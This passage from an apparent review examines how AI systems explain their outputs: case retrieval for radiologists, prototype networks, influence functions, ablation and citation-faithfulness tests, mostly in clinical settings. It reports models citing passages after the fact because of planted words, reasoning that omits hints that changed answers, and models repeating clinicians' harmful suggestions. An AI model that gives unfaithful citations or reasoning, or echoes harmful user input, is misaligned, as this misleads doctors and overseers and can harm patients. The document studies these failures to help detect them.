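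Rumberger, Lim and colleagues later made that comparison in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025). They had 36 radiologists in Berlin diagnose growths in and around the eye from MRI scans. These growths are rare, and most of the radiologists had little experience with them. Each radiologist read four scans with a similar-case search and four without it, and could use Google and radiology reference sites throughout. The radiologists made 91 correct diagnoses out of 144 without the search (63 per cent) and 106 out of 144 with it (74 per cent). They averaged about four and a quarter minutes per scan either way. The *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

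Rumberger and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 56 per cent for readings where the radiologist used only the ordinary references to 71 per cent where they used only the new search. This comparison is less fair because it leaves out readings where the radiologist recognised the diagnosis at once and looked nothing up. There were 43 such readings without the search, about 80 per cent of them correct, but only 11 with it. Excluding more of these easy readings from the group without the search makes that group's result look worse.

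The search may also have misled some radiologists. On three of the 48 scans, two out of three radiologists were right without the search, and none out of three were right with it. With so few radiologists per scan, these drops could be due to chance, or similar-looking scans with the wrong diagnosis could have convinced the radiologists.

Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested a commercial search tool for lung disease. Two trainees read 14 scans without the tool, then read the same scans with it six weeks later. They got 10 of 28 readings right without it and 13 with it, and one trainee accounted for the whole improvement. Böttcher and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the software improves trainees' accuracy, but a difference of three readings could easily be chance. The software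 searches for regions similar to one the user outlines on the scan, so the results also depend on where the user draws the outline.

Outside medicine, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites results from human participants on a census data set and a set of short biographies. On both, people did better with an AI prediction and similar training cases than with a prediction and a LIME explanation, or with no AI help. The comparison with no help doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cases rather than the prediction.

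### Prototypes inside the model

A nearest-neighbour display can accompany any model, including one that makes no use of the cases shown. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, instead made comparison with stored examples part of the model's calculation. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds. It divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, each a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch, at a distance *d*, and calculates a similarity score:

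log [ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε) ]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is high when *d* is close to 0 and falls towards 0 as *d* grows. The network then calculates a weighted sum of the scores for each species and converts the sums into probabilities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the score was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

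Each prototype begins as a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any picture. During training, the software replaces it with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. A screen can therefore show part of the new photograph beside part of a real training photograph, along with the network's similarity score for the two.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, gives three reasons researchers consider them interpretable: the prediction depends only on the prototypes, a simple weighted sum combines their scores, and each prototype represents a meaningful part of an image. The first two follow from the design, so the comparisons determine the output. It is less certain that a person can tell from two pictures why the network rated them as similar.

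Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that ProtoPNet can find similarities that people don't see and miss ones that they do. In one experiment, they took photographs that the network had classified correctly and added noise too faint for a person to see. The network still named the right species, but in one photograph it matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly, with a higher score than the real head had received before. Someone has to design such noise deliberately, and the paper gives examples rather than a failure rate.

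The other experiment is closer to ordinary practice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species, as could happen when data come from different places. They then tested the network on photographs of those species in compressed and original form. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the originals, and accuracy fell too. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, even though its display highlighted parts of the bird.

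A hospital could have the same problem if most of its cancer scans came from one machine. The screen would show two tumours side by side, but their similarity score would depend partly on that machine's image noise. A false match between two patches of lung is much harder to notice than one between a belly and a head, so Hoffmann and colleagues urge particular caution with medical images. Training on deliberately altered images made their networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

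### Estimating the influence of a training example

Most models store no prototypes, but their training examples still shaped them. The direct way to measure the effect of one example is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions, which takes a full training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on the present case *z*′ is

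*I*(*z*, *z*′) = −∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a number that increases as the model's prediction for a case gets worse, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.

- ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction and strength of the training example's effect on the parameters. It tends to be large for examples that the trained model still predicts badly.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for the resistance of the other training examples. If they hardly constrain the parameters in some direction, a single example can shift them a long way.
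- ∇*L*(*z*′) converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the present case.

With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes that loss by about −*I*/*n*.

For example, a model might predict the same length of stay for every hospital patient, with half the squared error as its loss. Four past patients stayed 4, 4, 5 and 7 days, so the best prediction is their average, 5. A new patient stays 6 days, which gives a loss of 0.5. The gradient is 5 − 7 = −2 for the seven-day patient and 5 − 6 = −1 for the new one, and *H* is 1. The influence is −(−1)(1)(−2) = −2, so removing the seven-day patient should raise the loss by 2/4, or 0.5. Retraining on the other three patients gives a prediction of 4.33 and a loss of 1.39, an actual increase of 0.89. The estimate has the right direction but is too small because the removed patient is a quarter of the data. With thousands of patients,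 the estimated and actual increases would be almost equal.

A training example's influence on a prediction is different from its similarity to the new case. Koh and Liang trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that made the model less confident that a new 7 was a 7. A nearest-neighbour search would miss this effect. An influential example may therefore help an engineer find a wrongly labelled record but seem irrelevant to a doctor who expected a similar patient.

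For a patient whose outcome isn't known yet, the software can use the model's own prediction in place of the true answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this and reverses the sign, so a positive score means removing the training example would make the model less confident. A screen that shows influence scores has to state which sign convention it uses.

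### The cost and reliability of influence estimates

Calculating and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations for a model with *p* parameters. That is trivial for a logistic regression with 20 inputs, but the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Approximations avoid building the full Hessian, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied one to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

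The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. It measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that both methods rank the training examples in the same order. For a very small network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) replies that the reason for this fragility remains unclear. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*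 (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly on these models in most settings, partly because a change in the parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

Retraining is itself an uncertain standard for measuring a training example's influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can produce different models because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) finds that influence scores vary considerably when only the order changes. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), earlier work showed that practical influence calculations can measure a meaningful quantity that differs from the effect of removing an example. A screen shown to a doctor should therefore not include the claim that the prediction would have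 been different without a certain past patient's data unless someone has retrained the model to check.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained some small language models on a collection of text, and others on the same text without the sentences that contained certain facts or grammatical patterns. For each question that only the models trained on the full text got right, they examined the ten sentences scored as having the most influence on the answer. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of these sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35 per cent named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France.

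For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact named only one of the two things that the fact connects. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may still have influenced the answer, since a model can learn an association from many partial mentions. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points, which also suggests that the models learned partly from other text. But a reader can't use a sentence that mentions only Paris to check which country Paris is in. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, so the proportions may not be the same for those.

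### Matching an answer to its training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, take a simpler approach to the training data of a language model and search it for the model's exact words. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. For the largest model, the data amount to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool searches them in five steps:

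1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch, so long stretches with rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
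4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, the keyword formula described earlier, using the question and the answer together as the query.

The tool does the first step quickly by using an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. It takes the answer from a given word onwards and finds where that text would fit in the index. One of the two entries next to that place shares the longest run of words with the text. The whole search took about four and a half seconds on average.

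A match proves that the words were in the training data. For example, it can show that a calculation in a model's solution to an exam problem was in its training data. A match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer, because the tool searches for the finished text without using any information about how the model produced it. The tool would return the same documents if a person had typed the sentence. If a thousand pages contain the phrase, removing the displayed page from the training data would probably not change the answer. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently.

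Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A sentence about stopping spironolactone could match a current guideline, an outdated one or a comment on a forum. An exact search also misses rewording, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that the text is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a code snippet first after someone renamed its variables.

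### Which cases reach the screen

Even with a sensible measure of similarity, the choice of which cases to show can mislead. Suppose 12 of the 20 past images nearest to a new one are benign and 8 are cancer, and the model predicts benign. If the screen shows the five nearest cases that share the predicted diagnosis, the doctor sees five benign images and no sign of the eight cancers. Pathologists who worked with Cai and colleagues wanted to see the closest look-alikes from other diagnoses, and one described this as a safety net for asking "what else could this look like?" A display can report the count, 12 to 8, and add the nearest case with a different diagnosis. It should also show how near that case is, since there will almost always be one, even if it looks little like the new image.

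A nearest-neighbour search returns the nearest cases even when none is close. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, recommends these systems especially for rare and complex conditions, but rare conditions are the ones a database is most likely to lack. If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a database of 5,000 patients has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no example. The search will then present other diseases as the best matches. Every disease in Rumberger and colleagues' test was in the data they had used to develop the tool, so their results don't show how doctors would respond to a search with no correct match. The lung software in Böttcher and colleagues' study doesn't consider normal scans, so a doctor who searches with a scan of a healthy lung may see only diseases. Designers can set a maximum distance and display "no close match" beyond it, but they have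 to choose that distance by testing.

The rules for admitting cases to a database also matter. Rumberger and colleagues accepted only clear scans taken before treatment from patients with a confirmed diagnosis. These rules keep wrong labels and treatment effects from misleading the reader, but they exclude patients whose doctors never reached a firm diagnosis, and a new patient may resemble those patients most.

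Past outcomes also depend on what doctors did. All four patients in the invented table had continued spironolactone. Suppose the database also held patient E, who was identical to the new patient on arrival but whose doctor stopped the drug at once, so the potassium never rose. A screen that showed E's good outcome without the treatment would seem to support continuing the drug. In the Saudi hospital study described earlier, doctors stopped spironolactone in all but two of the patients whose potassium was above 5.5, so those records contain little about what happens if such a patient continues. Displaying the treatment next to the outcome prevents this misreading, but it doesn't make patients who continued comparable to those who stopped, because the doctors may have let those two continue because they seemed less at risk.

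Showing a past case reveals another patient's medical information. Removing the name may not be enough, since a colleague or neighbour can recognise someone from a rare tumour, an age and the name of a hospital. The risk is greatest for rare conditions, where a single close match is also most useful to the doctor. Prototype networks carry a similar risk because their prototypes are pieces of real training images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make personal details in training text easier to find. A hospital can limit who may open the full record and show everyone else an age range and a diagnosis, but a doctor who sees only those details can't check whether the earlier patient also had failing kidneys.

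## Testing whether the source shown drove the output

A guideline, a laboratory result or a past case can support an output that the model would have produced without it. Reading the source won't show whether it influenced the output. Testing that requires changing the model's input, or what happens inside the model, and checking whether the output changes.

### Faithfulness as a causal claim

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to systems that retrieve documents and cite them. It defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is stricter than the plain meaning of the word because it requires support as well as causation. In the earlier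 penicillin example, the note caused the warning, but citing it would still fail this definition because the note contradicts the warning.

A reader can't check the causal part of this definition, because a model can cite a document for the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany whether it got the fact from that document or from its training. Sometimes the system's design makes clear whether the source drove the output, as with the fixed potassium rule or with sources that the software found only after the model had written its answer. It is harder to tell when a language model has the documents in its input and cites them as it writes.

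Wallat and colleagues derive two checks that a faithful citation must pass. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get the fact from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. An unfaithful citation might also pass both checks.

### Removing one source at a time

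The simplest experiment is leave-one-out ablation, which removes a single source and measures how the output changes. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Software can therefore take the answer the model already gave, delete one source from the input, and calculate how probable the same answer is now. This takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the model, for each source. The score is often the fall in log probability:

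score = log *p*(answer | all sources) − log *p*(answer | all sources except this one)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how the model's probabilities change at each token of the answer. They compare the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the one in the answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and can't exceed log 2. They add up the divergence over the whole answer and select the sentence with the highest total. This sentence matched the evidence marked in three question sets about 10.7 per cent more often than earlier methods' choices did. But the marks show which sentences contain the evidence, so a match only indirectly suggests that the model used the sentence.

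Leave-one-out ablation can fail badly when two sources contain the same information. In the potassium case, suppose the reading of 6.2 appears in both the laboratory record and a nursing note, and a language model gives the advice to stop spironolactone with these probabilities:

| Where the reading appears | Probability of the advice |
|---|---|
| Laboratory record and nursing note | 0.95 |
| Laboratory record only | 0.94 |
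| Nursing note only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing either source alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, but removing both copies of the reading lowers it by 0.65. A display that used the single-removal scores would make the reading look almost irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each source's contribution over the orders in which the sources could be added. Whichever copy is added first raises the probability by 0.64 and the other raises it by 0.01, so each gets 0.325, and the two scores sum to the full 0.65.

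The Shapley values still don't show that either copy would have been enough alone. To show that, the software has to remove the copies together, so it has to find them first. A search for "6.2" would find both sources here but would miss a note that read "K high this morning". Such duplication is common in hospital records because clinicians often copy earlier notes.

Leave-one-out scores are too high when two sources affect the output only in combination. Suppose the probability of the advice falls from 0.95 to 0.30 if the reading, the protocol or both are missing. Each source then scores 0.65, and the two scores add up to 1.30, twice the drop from removing both.

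The tester also has to decide which words to score. If the answer is "Stop spironolactone, because potassium is 6.2", deleting the potassium reading from the input makes the number "6.2" improbable even if the recommendation would stay the same. The score for the whole sentence would then exaggerate the reading's effect on the recommendation. It is safer to score only the recommendation, or to generate several new answers without the reading and count how many still contain it.

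### Random removals and a linear fit

*ContextCite* removes random combinations of sources instead of one at a time. For each combination, the software records which sources remain and calculates the probability *p* of the original answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* remains and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the source's score. The left side is the log odds of the answer, which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The fit is sparse because a penalty on large weights sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits a long input if the answer depends on only a few of its sentences.

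In the potassium example, fitting the formula to the four probabilities without the penalty gives each copy of the reading a weight of about 1.90. Both copies get credit, which they didn't with leave-one-out scores. But the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.50 when neither copy is present, instead of the true 0.30, because a sum of separate contributions can't describe two sources that substitute for each other. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) nevertheless reports that linear formulas often predict the effects of random removals well.

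The researchers ran this approach with 32 to 256 removals per example, each requiring a forward pass. Leave-one-out ablation needs fewer passes for an input of ten sentences, but would need 2,000 for a patient's chart of 2,000 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for attribution by using the model's attention weights. A language model contains many components called attention heads. As the model generates each token, every head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The model calculates these weights anyway, so using them takes little extra computation. However, simply averaging them over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others.

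A model's attention heads serve different functions. When a small model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match, one head gave high weights to the distances of the three field goals, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the results of ablations, which remove parts of the source and measure how the output changes. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, but explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one pass. AT2's attributions were about as accurate as those from many ablations.

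AT2 needs access to the model's internal values, so a hospital can't apply it to a model it reaches only through a company's online service. AT2 also learns from ablations, so it can't be expected to correct the errors they produce when several sources contain the same information.

### Tracing an agent's work back through its steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several turns, calling software tools and reading the results. A hospital agent might fetch a potassium result, summarise it as "potassium high", and recommend stopping spironolactone several turns later. If a tester deletes the original result, the recommendation may not change, because the model's own summary remains in the input as a redundant copy.

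*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution method, applied once to the whole conversation, pointed to the preceding turn, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about whether the insurance applied. The claim depended instead on an earlier judgement about eligibility, which combined the customer's stated health reason with an insurance field in another tool result.

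Their tool starts from a claim and uses an existing attribution method to select up to three earlier turns. If the model wrote one of those turns, the tool traces that turn in the same way, going back up to eight levels. It stops when it reaches text from the user or the system's initial instructions. When it reaches the result of a tool call, it moves to the turn that requested the result and traces where the details of that request came from.

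Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, set some aside to choose the tool's settings, and report results for the other 3,592. Across four models, repeated tracing found between 82 and 94 per cent of the original sources, compared with between 11 and 38 per cent for a single pass.

These figures measure agreement with reference diagrams of where each claim came from. Language models drew the diagrams and people checked a sample, so the diagrams don't record what caused each claim. In the larger set of conversations, GPT-4.1 was the agent, but smaller models supplied the attributions. In that set, even a version that compared turns only by similarity of meaning, without looking inside any model, raised the share of sources found from 40 to 77 per cent. Repeated tracing also helped when each model traced conversations it had generated itself. The tool is therefore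 good at finding turns that could have supplied the information, and an auditor can use ablation to test whether those turns affected the claim.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text would change what a model cites. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for retrieval systems, questions from Google users with five passages for each. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that phrase, then ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when the model had classed it as relevant but never cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else.

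Khan and Bhuyan, whose reproduction of September 2026 includes the Joker example described earlier, found a gap in this design. A citation might change because of the edit to the input, or the model might have cited the passage anyway, so the test needs a control without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

effect of planting = rate of citing the passage with the planted words − rate without them

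The control rate is zero by design for retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the software always chose the most probable next token, so the model repeats its original answer and citation. For a passage taken from another question, the measured control rate was 0.2 per cent.

The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of these passages gave rates of 79 to 90 per cent with planting and 100 per cent without it, so planting did not explain the high rates. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues report no such control for their 55 per cent.

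The reproduction also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. Its base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one in the Joker example. Three search agents, built from the same model, had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. These are the percentages of claims whose citation followed a planted four-word phrase into a passage that the model hadn't cited:

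| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did significantly better than the base model on any set, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result makes sense because the reward depended only on the answer, not on the citation. But the agents had learned to run their own searches, and in this test they all received the same five passages, so it doesn't show how they cite in normal use.

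The two studies used different prompts and chose phrases differently, so the base model's rate of 14.0 per cent on Natural Questions, against 57 per cent for Command R+ earlier, doesn't show that models have improved. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the answers in which the original phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. The low rate on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the web rather than Wikipedia, shows how much the result depends on the material.

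### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization, but acknowledge that the model may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage with the planted phrase does contain some of the claim's wording. They haven't checked the cases by hand to see how often this applies. They also always planted the phrase at the end of a passage, and a model might favour text in that position.

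Even if the citation moved because the model was matching words, the original citation may have been faithful. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the passage about him both times and then chosen which passage to cite by matching words. In that case, only the second citation would have been wrong.

A citation that stays in place also proves little about whether the model used the cited passage. The model could produce the name from training, compare the passages by meaning, ignore the planted words, and cite a passage it never needed. The 14 per cent measures how easily a few misplaced words can move a citation. It is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations.

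A tester can check whether the original citation drove the output by editing the fact itself. In the Joker example, the tester would replace Ledger's name with another actor's wherever it appears in the passages. If the model still answers "Heath Ledger" and cites the altered passage, the name came from somewhere else. In the ward example, the tester would change the potassium from 6.2 to 4.6 in both the laboratory record and the nursing note. If the model still advises stopping spironolactone because of high potassium, the displayed reading isn't driving the advice.

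If editing the passage changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model responds to the passage, but it doesn't fully establish what produced the original answer. When the passage and the model's training agree, either could be enough to produce the answer, just as either copy of the potassium reading was enough.

### Tracing the citation inside a model

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, published in June 2026, uses activation patching to look for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same structure. They then copied one component's internal values from one run into the other and measured how much the model's tendency to cite changed.

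To measure that tendency, they took the model's score for an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, and subtracted its score for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. If *D* is this difference, the effect of a patch is

(*D* after patching − *D* with the unrelated document) / (*D* with the relevant document − *D* with the unrelated document)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the tendency to cite.

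One question was about the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." An early layer of the model processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model then links it to the same word in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. This suggests that those values carried a kind of marker for a name that also occurs in the document.

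Many components in later layers then contribute to the decision. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. The model's internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the decision. The researchers infer that the model may choose citations by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

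The researchers also tested whether changing these components would correct the model's citations. Increasing the output of the components that favour citing by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Reducing the output of necessary components by 40 per cent removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. When they strengthened the components across the whole question set, the model cited relevant documents more often, and irrelevant ones slightly more often. The components therefore control how readily the model cites, but changing them doesn't make the model rely more on the documents it cites.

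The evidence comes from short questions about single facts, with one document at a time, and the detailed analysis used only questions with the same sentence structure. The researchers also applied their changes to 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, where the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1 to only 2.4 per cent. If a clinical model relied on matching names in this way, it could cite a document that merely mentions spironolactone as support for a claim about the drug.

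### Influences missing from the list of sources

An output can also depend on things that no list of sources includes, such as the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. In the potassium example, the model still gave the advice with a probability of 0.30 when neither copy of the reading was present. That probability came from its memory and the rest of the input, such as the patient's drug list. Running the model with no documents gives a rough measure of how much it can answer from memory, and a display could warn the reader when the answer stays the same without them.

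The user's own opinion also influences the output. A doctor may type a suspected diagnosis before asking for advice, and a model that repeats it can appear to confirm it independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 20 times per case. They gave each model the case in three ways: alone, with an expert's reasoning, and with reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended harmful steps. They instructed the models to do their own analysis.

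The expert's reasoning increased the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from models repeating the expert's list, which included the correct diagnosis. The misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting was almost unaffected.

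The models also repeated harmful suggestions in their plans. After the misleading input, the average share of the clinician's harmful steps rose by 34 percentage points in GPT-4o's plans and by at most about half a point in those of the Gemini 3 Pro versions. The study didn't test citations, but they could hide this influence. A screen might list the laboratory results and a guideline beside a diagnosis that the model included mainly because the doctor had suggested it. The doctor would then count the same opinion twice, as with the blood tests ordered at 4 am.

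Lopez and colleagues found several ways to reduce the problem:

- Adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident restored the lost diagnoses in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5, it didn't reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous steps.
- Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. It kept about 73 per cent of the helpful ones.
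- Asking the model for its own diagnosis before entering the clinician's view prevents the view from affecting that first answer.

Running the model with and without the clinician's opinion works like an ablation, and the screen could show any difference between the two answers.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal such influences. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a reader may take these steps as an account of what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its reasoning. *How Do LLMs Cite?* cites this work as a parallel to its own finding, since in both cases the text can look like a record of the process without being one.

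Later work found related problems in search agents. Khan and Bhuyan cite VERITAS, a 2025 study in which the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch did not always match the searches they ran, the information they found or the answers they gave. But Wallat and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models rely heavily on written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Ablation can also help distinguish these cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid parts of a reasoning model's intermediate steps and measured how the probability of its final answer changed.

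### Training a model to cite what it used

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) use ablation to choose citations and to train a model to produce better ones. Their score for a proposed citation combines two tests. If the cited text is *necessary*, removing it should make the statement less probable. If it is *sufficient*, the statement should remain probable when the cited text is the only source left. Adding the two log-probability differences gives

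score = log *p*(statement | only the cited sources) − log *p*(statement | all sources except those cited)

The potassium example shows what this score favours. Suppose the input also contains a physiotherapy note that has no effect on the advice:

| Sources cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory record | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Laboratory record and nursing note | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
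| Physiotherapy note | 0.30 | 0.95 | −1.15 |

The method would cite both copies of the reading. This explains what drove the advice better than leave-one-out scores do, but a doctor might mistake the copies for two independent measurements. A display should show that they come from the same blood sample.

For each statement, the software generates ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest score. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on about 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. This training reduces the need to generate and compare several citations.

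The test used an eight-billion-parameter model that others had already trained to cite, and covered five kinds of long-document task. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the software chose among ten citations, to 77.9 with training alone, and to 79.1 with both. The chosen citations tended to be longer, so the training had to correct for length to keep the model from simply learning to cite more text. Without this correction, F1 on one question set was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

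GPT-4o's scores measure how well the cited sources support the statements, so they don't show how much more often the new citations point to the source that led the model to write the statement. The software also changes only the citation, so if the model wrote a statement from memory, a new citation can't change where it came from. Designs that restrict the model to selected evidence address that problem more directly.

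Khan and Bhuyan suggest another kind of training, in which the model loses reward whenever its citation follows a planted phrase, but they haven't trained a model this way. Such training might teach the model to resist misleading words without making it rely on the passages it cites.

### Testing these methods in hospitals

Of the studies described here, only Lopez and colleagues' focused on clinical decisions. They used published case records in simulated conversations and did not test whether the displayed sources caused the recommendations. The planting tests used general questions, and *SelfCite* used long documents such as government reports. Tang and colleagues used customer-service and workplace conversations, some of which concerned medical services, but none tested advice on treating a patient. None of the studies tested a system in a cockpit or an industrial control room.

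A hospital therefore can't use the published rates to predict how often its own system's citations would be unfaithful. It can run the simpler tests on stored cases by changing a decisive reading everywhere it appears, removing the clinician's opinion, or withholding all the documents. The hospital must be able to rerun the system with altered inputs, but it doesn't need access to the model's internal values. Because a model may give different answers to the same input, the hospital needs to run each version of a case several times. The results apply only to the system as tested, so the hospital has to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the search software.

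## Systems that compute the output from the evidence they show

The tests in the last section show afterwards whether a source influenced an output. Designers can instead build a system whose output can depend only on the evidence it displays. The fixed potassium rule described earlier works this way, and so did some of the first medical programs.

### MYCIN's rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It contained if-then rules from medical experts, each with a number for how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

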